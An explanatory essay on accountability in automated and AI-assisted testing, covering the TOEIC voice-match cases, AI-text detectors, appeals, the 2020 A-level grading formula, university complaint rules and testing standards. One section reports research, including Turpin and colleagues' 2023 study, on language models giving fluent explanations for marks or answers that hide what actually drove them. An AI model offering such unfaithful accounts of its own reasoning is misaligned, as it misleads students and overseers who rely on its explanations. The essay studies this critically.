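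Political criticism grew, and in July 2019 the parliamentary group reported that the evidence was "confused, misleading, incomplete and unsafe", according to EIN's *New decision departs from SM and Qadir* (2022). But in March 2022 the tribunal's two most senior judges re-examined the evidence in *DK and RK* and firmly disagreed. They called the voice recognition process "clearly and overwhelmingly reliable" in showing that the same voice had appeared repeatedly. They thought it highly probable that a person with an invalid result had cheated, and very unlikely that a bare denial would change that conclusion. The Home Office later told Parliament that it saw no need for a major change of approach, according to Parallel Parliament.

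In the Upper Tribunal case *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Varkey & Anor* (2024), a nurse from India challenged an accusation that he had cheated on a TOEIC test in 2012. He had met the required standard for speaking, but not reading, in earlier tests of another kind. The Home Office granted him leave to work in 2014, then refused his next application in 2017 because of the TOEIC test. His lawyers argued that a dishonest centre could run the test twice, with honest candidates in one room and proxies in a hidden one, and upload only the proxies' recordings. The centre could then collect ordinary fees from honest candidates, who would pass without suspecting anything.

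The tribunal accepted that some centres had hidden rooms and that a candidate could be a victim of this method without knowing it. But it considered simpler frauds in which the candidate colluded much more likely, and found that the nurse had cheated. A lower tribunal had allowed his appeal. The final decision came almost 12 years after the test.

The argument in *Varkey* matters because careful listening could not have answered it. If the centre had swapped the recordings, two honest and skilful listeners would have correctly identified a proxy's voice, and the accusation would still have been false. The tribunal had good grounds to think a swap unlikely. It also found no sign of the kind of software faults behind the Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system made it look as if British sub-postmasters had stolen money. But if a swap did happen, an honest candidate would have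 almost no way to show it.

### Who answered for the errors

By March 2019, at least 11,356 people with an invalid or questionable result had left Britain, 2,468 of them by force, though not necessarily because of the test. Tribunals had heard about 12,500 appeals, and students had won about 40 per cent of them, according to the National Audit Office. Students could win without proving their innocence, because most appealed on human rights grounds and could succeed if, for instance, they had a British child. The Home Office analysed the reasons only for the first 385 appeals it lost. In 17 per cent of these, the student had proved their innocence, and in another 57 per cent the department had failed to prove that the student cheated.

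By April 2019, criminal courts had convicted 25 organisers of the fraud. ETS lost its licence to test visa applicants. A three-year investigation found no evidence that the company or its employees had been complicit. The Home Office then sued ETS Global, the subsidiary that ran the tests in Britain, which settled for £1.6 million in 2018. The department estimated that the affair had cost it £21 million. It did not sue the American parent, which had analysed the voices, and the settlement compensated the government rather than wrongly accused students.

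The Home Office had to explain itself to auditors, a committee of MPs and the courts, so in Bovens's terms it was called to account more than once. But each tribunal had to decide whether one student had cheated. None had the task of finding other people whom the same process might have wronged, so a student's successful case did not help those who had already gone home.

These events count against the view that requiring a human judgement is protection enough, because two people judged every voice match. They fit the fourth view better. ETS chose the software, trained the listeners and kept the recordings, and the Home Office chose to cancel visas before an independent expert had examined any of this. No individual listener, or caseworker reading a list, could have corrected those decisions.

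In 2026 the Home Office still treats an ETS finding as strong evidence, and a student needs more than an assertion of innocence to rebut it. Its instructions cite a 2023 Court of Appeal ruling that even consistent and apparently sincere testimony is not enough if viewed in isolation. The instructions also contain safeguards that students lacked in 2014. Caseworkers can send a "minded to refuse" letter, which asks for information before a decision. Because applicants must have the chance to challenge an allegation of deception, caseworkers also may not dismiss a human rights claim as clearly unfounded over a TOEIC test unless a court or tribunal has already found deception.

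A person who clears her name gets a modest remedy. If she is in Britain and meets the other requirements, she usually gets six months' leave in which to apply for another visa. If she has already left, the only appropriate remedy under the instructions is a free visa application. The Upper Tribunal (2025) was hearing an appeal by one of the original test-takers in August 2025, more than a decade after the *Panorama* broadcast.

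### When there is no recording to check

A student flagged by an AI-text detector has less to dispute than one accused on the basis of a recording, even if the recording is hard to obtain. These detectors use patterns in the wording to estimate how likely it is that a language model wrote a passage. Unlike plagiarism software, they have no copied source to show, because a chatbot generates new text. A teacher who rereads the essay and agrees that it sounds artificial adds only a second impression of the same sentences.

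In its April 2026 advice note, *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment*, Ofqual accepts that technological tools can help to identify cases for investigation. It tells awarding organisations to treat these tools as sources of evidence, not as "sole determinants", and to consider the risk of false positives and false negatives. The note creates no new requirements, but Ofqual's conditions already make awarding organisations responsible for preventing, investigating and managing malpractice, so they could hardly answer a complaint by attributing the decision to detection software.

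Small error rates add up in coursework. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one honest essay in a hundred, and a pupil submits ten honest essays during a course. If the errors were independent, she would have an almost 10 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. But the errors may not be independent. If the detector mistakes her plain, regular sentences for a machine's, it may flag her repeatedly, and a teacher could easily take the third flag as confirmation of the first two, even though all three came from the same mistake.

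Independent evidence must come from outside the detector. The pupil may have notes, earlier drafts or a document history showing the essay being written over several evenings. Her teacher can compare the essay with work she wrote in class. Someone who did not make the accusation can ask her why she chose a certain example or what she meant by a difficult sentence. None of this is conclusive, since a nervous pupil may explain her own work badly and a dishonest one may have studied the chatbot's essay. But unlike having a second teacher look at the detector's score, each of these checks could produce evidence in her favour.

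Such an inquiry takes time, and Ofqual warns that moderators who focus too much on finding AI may neglect the rest of their work. It suggests reducing the need for accusations, for example by supervising more of the work, setting more specific tasks or, if nothing else works, replacing the assessment. Each of these measures also has drawbacks. For example, cutting off the internet makes cheating harder, but it also stops pupils from showing that they can do research.

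Before an awarding organisation takes away a pupil's mark, it should be able to tell her what she is accused of doing and show her the evidence. If all it has is a percentage from a detector, she can only deny the accusation, and nobody at the hearing can test her denial or the percentage.

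## Can a test-taker get reasons and a real appeal?

A pupil who gets an exam mark without an explanation is in much the same position as a student accused because of a detector's percentage. She can say the result is wrong, but she has no reasoning to dispute. She needs someone who can explain the mark and someone with the power to change it.

A test-taker can have an appeal without being given reasons. In England, a school can ask an exam board to review an A-level mark, and a second examiner decides whether the first mark was reasonable under the mark scheme. The reviewer doesn't have to know what the first examiner was thinking, and could check a mark from software in the same way. An appeal without reasons is weaker, though, because the pupil has to decide whether to ask for it without knowing what went wrong. A second reading of her essay also reveals little about other pupils who lost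 marks because of the same problem.

### Whether critics hold AI to a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, would ask software for the kind of reasons people ordinarily give each other, not a full account of its workings. They review evidence that much human decision-making is opaque, and they worry that people hold software to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent humans can be. Examiners cannot fully explain their marks either. An examiner may sincerely say that she took a mark off for weak evidence when tiredness or untidy handwriting had more to do with it.

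In three experiments by Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues, people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), in a digest for the British Psychological Society, the team's explanation is that people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill opposes an argument with two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker. The second is that, if so, people are mistaken to be concerned that AI should be more transparent.

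*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes the claim that human and AI decision-making are equally opaque. People who give a reason for a decision often hold themselves to it afterwards. An examiner who tells a colleague that she deducts a mark for unsupported claims will probably take more care to do so on the next script, and the colleague can object if she doesn't. Giving the explanation therefore makes it a more accurate account of how she marks. A program can print the same explanation, but doing so doesn't make it more likely to mark the next script that way.

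People also make decisions within institutions. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) concedes that people can be biased and hard to read, but says organisations compensate with written criteria, training and panels. Exam boards, for example, have mark schemes and senior examiners. A pupil can point to a line in the mark scheme that her answer satisfied without knowing what the examiner was thinking. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) makes a similar reply to Zerilli and colleagues. It argues that a decision's legitimacy depends partly on how the powerful reached it and whether they had the authority to make it, and that explaining this does not depend only on insight into one person's mind.

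People and software might deserve different treatment even if they were equally opaque. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend higher standards for algorithms in two kinds of situation. Scale seems a good reason for a higher standard in testing, since a scoring engine can repeat one mistake on every script. Some philosophers think organisations should automate important decisions only if they can explain and justify the results to the people affected. Others think rigorous performance testing, evaluated by a public body, can justify using software that nobody can explain.

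Zerilli and colleagues are probably right about individual minds. But much of what makes up for an examiner's opacity can also be provided when software does the marking. An exam board can publish the mark scheme, test the engine and have people hear appeals. Critics who still rejected the software only because nobody could inspect its workings would then be applying a double standard. It is not a double standard to object when a board replaces both the examiner and the supervision of her work with a score from software.

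### Why a model's reasons may not be the real ones

A language model can easily supply the everyday kind of reasons for a mark. If someone asks why an essay received 11 out of 20, the model will write a fluent paragraph about thin evidence and a rushed conclusion. Those criticisms may describe the essay quite well even if they had no effect on the mark.

A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before. If it gives the mark first, the reasons that follow cannot have influenced the mark. The model is generating a plausible justification for a mark of 11, and might have generated an equally plausible one for a 14 if somebody had inserted that number instead. Developers can improve on this by having the model write its analysis first. The analysis can then affect the mark, but so can factors it leaves out.

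In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample multiple-choice questions arranged so that the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and supported it with step-by-step reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern.

An AI model's explanation of an essay mark could also misstate the reasons for it. The University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment*, which summarises the OpRaise study of psychology essays, reports that AI marks were too sensitive to essay length and range of vocabulary, while human markers gave priority to the quality of the reasoning. A model whose mark depended partly on length might well explain the mark by discussing the argument instead. The models' comments were also three to eight times as long as the lecturers' and not always useful for learning, according to 24 Kanal. A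 student could therefore receive a much longer explanation of her mark that was no more accurate.

Separate marks for each criterion can mislead a student, even though they look more informative than a paragraph. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* describes a study in which researchers had two versions of ChatGPT grade 50 undergraduate bioscience essays against seven criteria. The overall marks were fairly close to human marks on average, although in one case they were 40 points apart out of 100. The marks for individual criteria differed considerably more. The study did not test whether the reasons the software gave were the real reasons for its marks. Still, a student who trusted the breakdown might spend a week improving her structure because of a low mark that a lecturer would not have given.

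Researchers can look for what influenced a mark without relying on the model's own explanation. Saliency analysis, for example, highlights the words that seem to have affected the output most, though Williamson warns that such methods can also produce misleading explanations. A more direct check is to change the essay. If the model's stated reason was thin evidence, an examiner could add two good examples and run the software again. If the mark stays at 11 but rises when she pads the essay with repetition, thin evidence was probably not the main reason.

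### What the EU's Court of Justice requires

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice endorsed a similar way of explaining automated decisions to the people they affect, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because she failed an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and she asked for an explanation. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions covered by Article 22, and the court had to decide what that phrase meant.

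It ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. The company might do this by telling her how much different data would have changed the result, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it would have to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh both sides' interests and decide how much she could see.

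The same right should apply to a candidate whose test result counts as a solely automated decision. The court had already held in 2017, in the case of Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam, that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. A testing company with an older, feature-based scoring engine could probably comply easily. It might tell a candidate that she would have scored 5 instead of 4 with half as many grammatical errors. A company using a language model could generate the same sentence in seconds, but it would have to check that the sentence was true, because the court requires an account of what the company actually did.

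The ruling gives a candidate an explanation that should help her contest her mark, but it does not entitle her to a better one. It does not bind British courts. If a person had a real part in the decision, a candidate in the EU would have to wait for the AI Act's separate right to an explanation to take effect.

### Academic judgement in UK universities

A university student in England or Wales who has exhausted her university's own procedures can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which received more than 4,000 new complaints in 2025, according to its *Scheme Consultation* (2026). But even if she knows exactly why she received a mark, the Higher Education Act 2004 prevents the OIA from considering her complaint "to the extent that it relates to matters of academic judgment".

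The OIA's *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)* explains that this exclusion covers only judgements on matters "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential", not every judgement an academic makes. These normally include marks, degree classes and whether feedback is correct. The OIA can still look at whether procedures were fair, what the facts were, how the university weighed the evidence and whether there was bias.

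The boundary of academic judgement is uncertain. According to Perlen, in *A Doctrinal Analysis of the Academic Judgment Immunity within Higher Education*, it has no single legal definition or test, although judges have applied the idea for centuries. In 2013 a student challenged the OIA in a plagiarism case, *R (Mustafa) v Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education*. His barristers' chambers, Gatehouse Law, concluded in *Higher education Academic judgment in student appeals* (2013) that no type of question is always one of academic judgement, so each case needs its own decision.

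The rule is sensible because an adjudicator with no training in chemistry shouldn't re-mark a chemistry dissertation, and without a limit like this, students could appeal against every disappointing grade. But the rule makes most sense if a chemist has read the dissertation.

Jim Dickinson builds on this in *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card*, which the higher education website Wonkhe published in October 2026. He argues that a student cannot dispute an expert's view but can dispute whether an expert formed one, because who or what decided a mark is a question of fact. Having an academic sign off on the software's mark may not preserve the protection because, in his view, AI saves time only when the academic skips most of the work of assessing the essay, and a mark approved that way is no longer the academic's own judgement.

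The closest case Dickinson cites went against the student. In the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), an MBA student complained that the feedback on their dissertation was too generic and that a detection tool had identified part of the feedback as AI-generated. The university denied using AI. The OIA thought it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account of how they had marked the work than to an unreliable detector. Two people had marked the dissertation, and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment. Dickinson argues that the marker's account will be different once AI is an official part of the process. A marker who says "I read the software's assessment and agreed with it" gives a much weaker answer.

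The OIA's proposed new rules help his argument because they describe academic judgement as a decision "that can only be made by someone who has the appropriate academic expertise", and software is not obviously "someone". The OIA opened a consultation on the draft in May 2026, has since closed it, and plans to put final proposals to its board later in the year. The University of Cambridge's *Academic Judgment* likewise refers to expertise that staff and external examiners "draw upon in reaching an academic decision", which implies that those people made the decision.

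However, the Act excludes "matters" of academic judgement, and a university could argue that the mark an essay deserves is such a matter whoever or whatever marked it. The OIA's draft explanatory note supports this reading, since it treats decisions about what mark to award as normally outside the OIA's remit. The note also allows the OIA to consider whether the university followed its own marking procedures and whether the process was unfair. Dickinson's argument would therefore probably win a student a re-mark by an expert rather than a higher mark from the adjudicator. If the university's procedures openly allowed software to mark, the student would have to show that the procedures themselves were unfair.

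Human markers do not always judge carefully either. Wonkhe's *Academic judgement now that's magic* describes workload models that gave academics 15 minutes to read, grade and comment on a 2,000-word essay, and a hypothetical judge who refuses to protect marking done with so little care. If a cursory reading by an overworked lecturer counts as academic judgement, it is hard to see why a similar reading with AI assistance should not. A consistent rule would depend in both cases on whether the expert formed a view of the work.

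Some students may find the new scheme harder to use. Dickinson, in *Students lose procedural rights in the OIA’s drive for simplicity*, welcomes the clearer definition but notes that the draft shortens the list of what the OIA can review. The draft also cuts the time limit for complaints from 12 months to six. At present, a student whose complaint the OIA rejects as a matter of academic judgement has 14 days to ask for a different reviewer to reconsider. The draft replaces this with a general power for the OIA to look again if it sees good reason. Rejected university applicants generally cannot use the OIA, so an applicant who loses a place because of a faulty language-test score would have to complain to the testing company.

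### The A-level grades of 2020

England's A-level pupils in 2020 could find out how Ofqual had calculated their grades, but most had no useful way to appeal. The government had cancelled the summer exams because of the pandemic, and the education secretary had directed Ofqual to keep national results as close as possible to those of earlier years. Ofqual's method, which people soon called "the algorithm", was a statistical formula, not machine learning. Ofqual's statisticians chose its rules and wrote them down, and in principle someone could have applied them by hand.

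For each subject, teachers sent the exam board the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and a ranking of the pupils from strongest to weakest. In larger groups, the formula used the ranking but ignored the teachers' grades. It started from the grades that the school's pupils had achieved in the subject over the previous three years, adjusted them if this year's pupils had better or worse results in earlier exams, and then gave them out in rank order.

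| Grade | Share of the school's pupils in past years | Pupils who receive it in 2020 | Their places in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2 | 1st and 2nd |
| B | 40% | 8 | 3rd to 10th |
| C | 30% | 6 | 11th to 16th |
| D | 20% | 4 | 17th to 20th |

The pupil in third place gets a B even if her teacher was sure she would get an A. In groups of about five or fewer, pupils received their teachers' grades, which were generally generous, and groups of up to about 15 received a mixture. Private schools had more small groups, and their share of A and A* grades rose more than twice as much as that of comprehensive schools.

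On results day, 13 August, Ofqual published a report of more than 300 pages on how the formula worked. A teacher who understood it could have told the third-placed pupil why she got a B. But the explanation was largely about pupils who had left the school years before, and nothing she wrote could have changed it.

She could not appeal in her own right. Her school could, but only on narrow grounds, such as the board using the wrong data or the school having changed so much that its past results were a poor guide. Disagreeing with the teacher's grade or ranking was not a ground for appeal. Two days before the results, the education secretary promised that pupils could appeal using their mock exam marks. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on Saturday 15 August and withdrew them within hours.

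On 17 August, Ofqual and the government abandoned the calculated grades and gave each pupil the teacher's grade unless the calculated one was higher. This corrected the certificates, but some universities had already filled their courses and asked students to wait a year. Protests and political pressure forced the change, and the appeals system played almost no part in it.

The prime minister later told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. This was misleading, because the formula had done what Ofqual designed it to do to meet a target ministers had set. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned that month, and the government removed the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education. The education secretary kept his post for another year. Ofqual's chair told MPs that the fundamental mistake had been to believe the public would ever accept this way of grading.

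There was some accountability by Bovens's definition, since MPs questioned those in charge and two officials lost their jobs. The people who carried out the policy faced heavier consequences than the minister who set it. Data protection law might not have helped pupils much either. Ofqual told the Information Commissioner's Office that the formula did not involve automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board staff took part in decisions about grades. If Ofqual was correct, a pupil had no right to human intervention under Article 22, even though no teacher or examiner had decided she deserved a B.

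### The other candidates

Bauckham regards the right to a second human review as a matter of natural justice, but in January 2026 he described a difficulty with applying it to marks from software (transcript in House of Commons Education Committee, *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation*, 2026). He asked what it would mean for the other candidates marked by the same algorithms if a reviewer overturned one of the AI's marks: "Are they all wrong, even if they have not asked for a review?"

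One overturned mark would be a reason to check whether they were, but not proof, since two examiners often disagree about an essay. Ofqual's conditions already require an awarding organisation that discovers a failure in its assessment process through an appeal to take reasonable steps to find other learners affected. The tribunals did less in the TOEIC cases, where one student's successful appeal did nothing for others accused on the basis of the same checks.

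A board could find other candidates affected by the same error more easily if it knew why the software had gone wrong. If a biology pupil won her appeal over the rotten roots, the board could search for every answer that mentioned rotting and have examiners mark those again. If the software had underrated an unusual history essay, the board might not know what to search for. The reasons for a wrong mark therefore matter to candidates who never appeal, because a board that can only replace one mark with another can do little for them. A board that has kept the version of the software it used in June can run it again on altered answers to look for the cause, whereas an examiner may no longer remember the script.

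Bauckham also asked what would happen if the AI maintained that it had made no mistake. This is easier to settle, because the board can decide in advance that the reviewer's mark stands. The reviewer should not have to refute a model's explanation of its mark, which is only more generated text.

### Whether candidates think AI marking is fair

Candidates may object to AI marking even if the marks are accurate and they can appeal. In the OpRaise study, students and staff saw human contact and judgement as fundamental. Many students said they would feel deceived if AI marked their work, according to Yael Benn of Manchester Metropolitan University, quoted by 24 Kanal. Staff warned that relying on AI could weaken trust and motivation. The OpRaise report advises universities to keep human authority, visibility and dialogue in assessment.

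The word "deceived" suggests that the objection is partly to secrecy, which a university could address by telling students how it marks. FE News' report on the Jisc pilot, *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach*, says that open and honest dialogue helped win students' support for AI in marking and feedback. But the pilot identified feedback on practice work as the most effective and least risky use of AI, so students who accept AI there may still object to it in a final exam.

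Surveys are a poor guide to how firmly people hold these views. Dickinson accepts that students tend to be "vehemently opposed" when asked whether academics should use AI in marking. But he gives this little weight, because such questions rarely specify the kind of marking, whether a person takes part, or what else the university could do with the money. Opinion may also differ between candidates. Williamson lists greater perceived fairness among the reasons for using AI in marking, and a student who suspects that her lecturer dislikes her might prefer to have software mark her work.

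Bonezzi's experiments suggest that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers because they overestimate how well they understand them. Candidates may therefore consider an examiner's mark fair without knowing any more about how she arrived at it than they would about a machine's. Their preference for a human examiner could still be reasonable, since they might also value having someone read their work, but their confidence would be weak evidence about the quality of the marking.

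An experiment could test whether students want a human marker or mainly want the chance to appeal to a human. Researchers could have both lecturers and software mark students' practice essays, tell each student truthfully whether a lecturer or the software produced her mark, and offer a random half of each group a review by a lecturer. If the offer made students nearly as satisfied with the software's marks as with the lecturers', a university could answer much of the objection to software marking by paying for good appeals. If the offer made little difference, students would probably want a person to read their work in the first place.

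## How testing organisations record oversight and responsibility

An audit trail is a record that lets an outsider reconstruct how an organisation made a decision and who made it. An exam board needs one when, for example, a pupil appeals in September against the mark for an essay marked in June. By then the examiner has read hundreds of other essays, and the vendor may have replaced the software. The board can explain the mark only if somebody wrote down which version of the software marked the essay, who checked the mark and what they changed.

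### Which documents carry the information

Testing organisations usually record oversight and responsibility in several documents, which different people write for different readers. The documents' names vary, and a small organisation may keep several of them in one file.

| Document | Who writes it | Who can usually read it | Question it should settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical manual | The test developer's researchers | Test users, and often anyone | What evidence supports the scores? |
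| Scoring specification | Assessment specialists, with the vendor's engineers | Staff, the vendor and sometimes the regulator | How should an answer become a mark? |
| AI policy | Senior managers and lawyers | Often the public | What may software do, and what must a person do? |
| Role assignments | Senior managers | Staff and the regulator | Who approves each step, and who can stop it? |
| Change log | The engineers who maintain the software | Staff, and the buyer if the contract allows it | Which version was running, and how did it differ from the last? |
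| Review records | Reviewers and the marking system | Staff and appeal panels | Did anyone check this result, and what did they do? |
| Incident report | The manager who deals with an error | The regulator and the buyer, seldom the public | What went wrong, for whom, and what has changed since? |
| Notice to candidates | The organisation that issues the result | Every candidate | Did AI take part, and how can I object? |

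The documents a candidate can read mostly describe the test in general. She could learn what happened to her own essay from the change log and the review record, but organisations tend to keep both private. UK data protection law gives her a right to the comments an examiner recorded about her work, but not to her own exam answers.

The documents are most useful when staff can get from one to the next. Suppose a school complains that a marking engine underrates pupils who write in short paragraphs. The board finds in the review records that version 4.2 marked all the essays in question, and in the change log that the vendor rebuilt the engine from new human marks and released that version on 3 June. The scoring specification contains nothing about paragraph length, so the engine has departed from it. The role assignments name the head of assessment as the person who approves new versions,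 and she should be able to produce the test results she relied on. The board can then find every essay that version 4.2 marked and have examiners reread the ones with short paragraphs. The board can do this only if the version number was recorded with each mark.

### What the joint Standards ask for

In the United States, the nearest thing to a common rule for recording oversight and responsibility is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by NCME, the APA and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The 2014 edition is free to download from the associations' *Standards* website.

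Standard 4.19 covers software that scores complex answers such as essays. Developers should document what answers at each score level are like, and the theory and evidence that justify using the algorithm. The accompanying comment calls for research before live use, such as measuring how often the algorithm agrees with human scorers, and for evidence that it is not systematically biased against some groups. The comment also notes that developers rarely publish their scoring rules, and that publishing them could help candidates gain marks without writing any better. When the rules are unpublished, developers should describe the algorithm's general characteristics and may have independent experts review it in confidence. This is a sensible way to handle secret scoring rules, but because the review is optional, a developer can describe its algorithm in general terms, decline the review and still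 follow the standard.

Standard 6.11 applies to computer-generated interpretations like the paragraph about the bus driver. Whoever reports them should make their sources, rationale and evidence available and describe their limitations. The comment warns that such interpretations may not take a person's circumstances into account, as happened in the driver's case. The publisher of an old cookbook program could comply by listing the research behind each stock paragraph. A company that uses a language model has no stock paragraphs to document, but it might have psychologists check a large sample of drafts against the underlying scores and publish the share of statements the scores supported. This would give psychologists a useful error rate, but it wouldn't identify the source of a particular sentence.

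Several other standards are relevant to records but don't mention AI. Developers should document how they write, review and try out questions. Those responsible for scoring should monitor its quality, and document and correct any systematic source of error. An organisation that finds a material error in its scores should send corrected reports as soon as practicable to everyone known to have the wrong ones, and explain the reason clearly. Massachusetts attributed its wrong essay scores to a "technical issue", which would probably not meet a strict reading of the requirement to explain the reason.

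The *Standards* is limited as a guide to accountability because it assigns duties to broad groups, such as test developers and test users. An organisation can follow it without naming anyone who must answer for a bad result. The associations that publish it also do not inspect tests or punish developers who ignore it. It has influence because others rely on it, including courts and the federal officials who review state tests.

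In June 2024 the associations announced the committee that would write a new edition of the Standards, in AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). The committee has since asked AERA and NCME members for their views on the chapters about scoring, documentation and the rights of test-takers. According to NCME's *President's Message* (2026) for June, the revision was on track for public comment in early autumn. It is unclear whether the draft came out on time or what it will require of organisations that use language models. Developers still have to follow the 2014 edition, because a draft can change after comments and each association's governing body approved that edition before it took effect.

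In NCME's August *President's Message* (2026), Kadriye Ercikan reported that a new task force on responsible AI had started planning its work. Its remit includes accountability, and it intends to produce briefs, checklists and exemplars for practitioners. A model review record would be a good place to start, since most existing guidance calls for organisations to document human oversight without showing what a useful entry looks like.

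### The publishers' guidelines

The International Test Commission, which promotes good testing practice across countries, and the Association of Test Publishers, a trade body, wrote guidelines for technology-based tests. Dozens of invited authors and ten advisory groups worked on the draft, which was open for comment until May 2022, according to the association's *New Guidelines for Technology-Based Assessment Open for Public Commentary Until May 15*. The two bodies published the final version that year, and the association followed it in 2024 with a white paper on writing AI policies for assessment organisations.

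The guidelines are voluntary and aim at best practice. Publishers know more than most people about how digital tests go wrong, so their advice is useful, but a trade body has little reason to write rules that a candidate could use against its members. The guidelines have had an effect mainly through companies that chose to build on them, such as Duolingo.

### Duolingo's standards

Duolingo published its own rules for AI in April 2023 and believes it was the first testing programme to do so. The third version, *The Duolingo English Test Responsible AI Standards* (Burstein, 2025), states that the 2014 edition of the joint *Standards* deals with responsible AI only in connection with automated essay scoring. This is slightly unfair, because Standard 6.11 also covers automated interpretations, but Burstein is right that the 2014 edition has little to offer a company whose software writes questions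 and helps to detect cheating. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (Burstein and LaFlair, 2024) similarly describes the 2014 edition as giving advice on early applications of AI.

Duolingo's document has four parts, on validity and reliability, fairness, privacy and security, and accountability and transparency. In the last part, the company explains, "Through documentation and explanations, we are holding ourselves accountable." Nearly everything in that part is therefore a promise to document something, including how the company's algorithms affect candidates and universities, what unintended risks they create, and what outside events have forced the company to change them. Such events might include a university raising its language requirements or a shift in the languages candidates speak.

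Duolingo's goals on human review are more specific than those of most organisations. It commits to recording which tasks people do themselves, such as labelling data, and which they only supervise, such as checking generated questions for hallucinations. It also commits to documenting the reviewers' qualifications and demographic make-up, the alerts and rubrics that help them, and the risk of automation bias. Under the goals, proctors should have a way to report bias they notice in the software. An auditor could use these records to tell whether suitable people were doing the checking.

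None of Duolingo's goals requires the company to record how long a reviewer spends on a question, how often reviewers overrule the software or what share of its errors they catch, so meeting the goals would not show whether the checking worked. The company could meet every goal on human review with reviewers who missed most of the mistakes. One goal might even discourage careful review. It requires processes that involve people to be "sustainable", which Burstein defines by time, cost and the need for outside contractors. It is reasonable to plan for these, but a manager could also cite the goal to justify cutting reviewers' hours.

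The document is also vague about who is responsible for what. It thanks its contributors by name and lists the kinds of expert who should supervise the software, including engineers, AI researchers and assessment researchers. It does not name a person or post with the duty to explain a wrong score or the power to withhold results. It commits to an appeals process for candidates whom Duolingo suspects of cheating, but not for those who think the software scored their essays wrongly.

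A legal disclaimer limits the promises further. Duolingo makes good-faith efforts to follow the standards, but its practice may differ from them at any time. The document is not meant to be legally binding, and the company may revise it whenever it likes. The disclaimer is honest, because the test changes constantly and Duolingo would soon break a promise of perfect compliance. But it also means that only Duolingo can hold itself to these standards. The company also keeps an internal database of its practices under each standard, which may be the closest thing it has to an audit trail. A large university that accepts the test would have good reason to ask to see it.

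### ETS's principles

The ETS principles in Matthew Johnson's 2025 report put accountability under the same heading as transparency and explainability. Duolingo's standards also group accountability with transparency. The other four ETS principles cover fairness, privacy, the educational effects of AI and continuous improvement.

Johnson's principle is in one respect more useful to a candidate than Duolingo's. He thinks it essential that everyone involved can see how AI reaches a decision and get a clear explanation of the outcome, which could mean telling a candidate why she scored 4 and not 5. Duolingo's goals on publication are about explaining the test to the public. But Johnson does not say who must give the explanation, how soon, or what happens if it is false. His short statements of the five principles also do not mention human review, although "human-in-the-loop" is among the report's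 keywords.

Johnson is more specific about fairness. Before testing for bias, he advises, developers should define the software's output, the human decision it is meant to reproduce, and the groups they want to compare. A scoring specification should include all three definitions. Suppose a developer reports that its engine agrees with "human scores" equally well for boys and girls. A buyer cannot evaluate this claim without knowing whether those scores came from one hurried reader or from two who had resolved their disagreements. A specification that followed Johnson's advice would include that information.

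Johnson writes as "we at ETS" and calls the principles ETS's own, but a notice at the front of the report says that positions in the series are the authors' and not necessarily those of ETS's officers and trustees. The notice appears throughout the research series, so ETS probably did not add it to escape these commitments. Johnson also thanks Amit Sevak, ETS's chief executive at the time, for comments on a draft. Even so, a candidate who quoted the principles in a dispute could be told that they were one scientist's opinion. Even a short AI policy signed by the officers would help her more.

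Ofqual's conditions, by contrast, deal with roles and say little about principles. Each awarding organisation in England must appoint a responsible officer as Ofqual's authoritative point of contact, though the officer does not personally take the blame for every wrong mark. The organisation must also notify Ofqual promptly of events that could seriously affect learners or standards. Duolingo and ETS could easily add a similar post to their own rules and give it the authority to stop the release of results.

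### California's bar exam

A missing record caused a lot of trouble in 2025 for the State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers. The State Bar had stopped using the national multiple-choice questions for its bar exam, partly to save money, and had commissioned its own. Many candidates lost time or work when the testing software crashed or froze during the new exam on 25 and 26 February.

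On 21 April the State Bar announced that it would ask the California Supreme Court to approve score adjustments. In the same announcement, it disclosed where the 171 scored multiple-choice questions came from.

| Source | Scored questions |
|---|---|
| Kaplan, a test-preparation company | 100 |
| An existing exam for first-year law students | 48 |
| ACS Ventures, the State Bar's testing consultants, with the help of AI | 23 |

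Candidates learned almost eight weeks after the exam that AI had helped write about one in seven of the questions. The Supreme Court, which oversees the State Bar, said it had not known either. The consultants knew, but the information had not reached the people who would have to answer for the exam in public.

The use of AI was not forbidden. A few months earlier, the court had encouraged the State Bar to consider new technologies, such as AI, that might make the exam more reliable and cheaper. The State Bar could also defend the questions, because panels of reviewers and a subject expert had checked them before the exam, and the multiple-choice questions as a whole had exceeded its reliability target of 0.80. Reliability measures how consistently a test ranks candidates.

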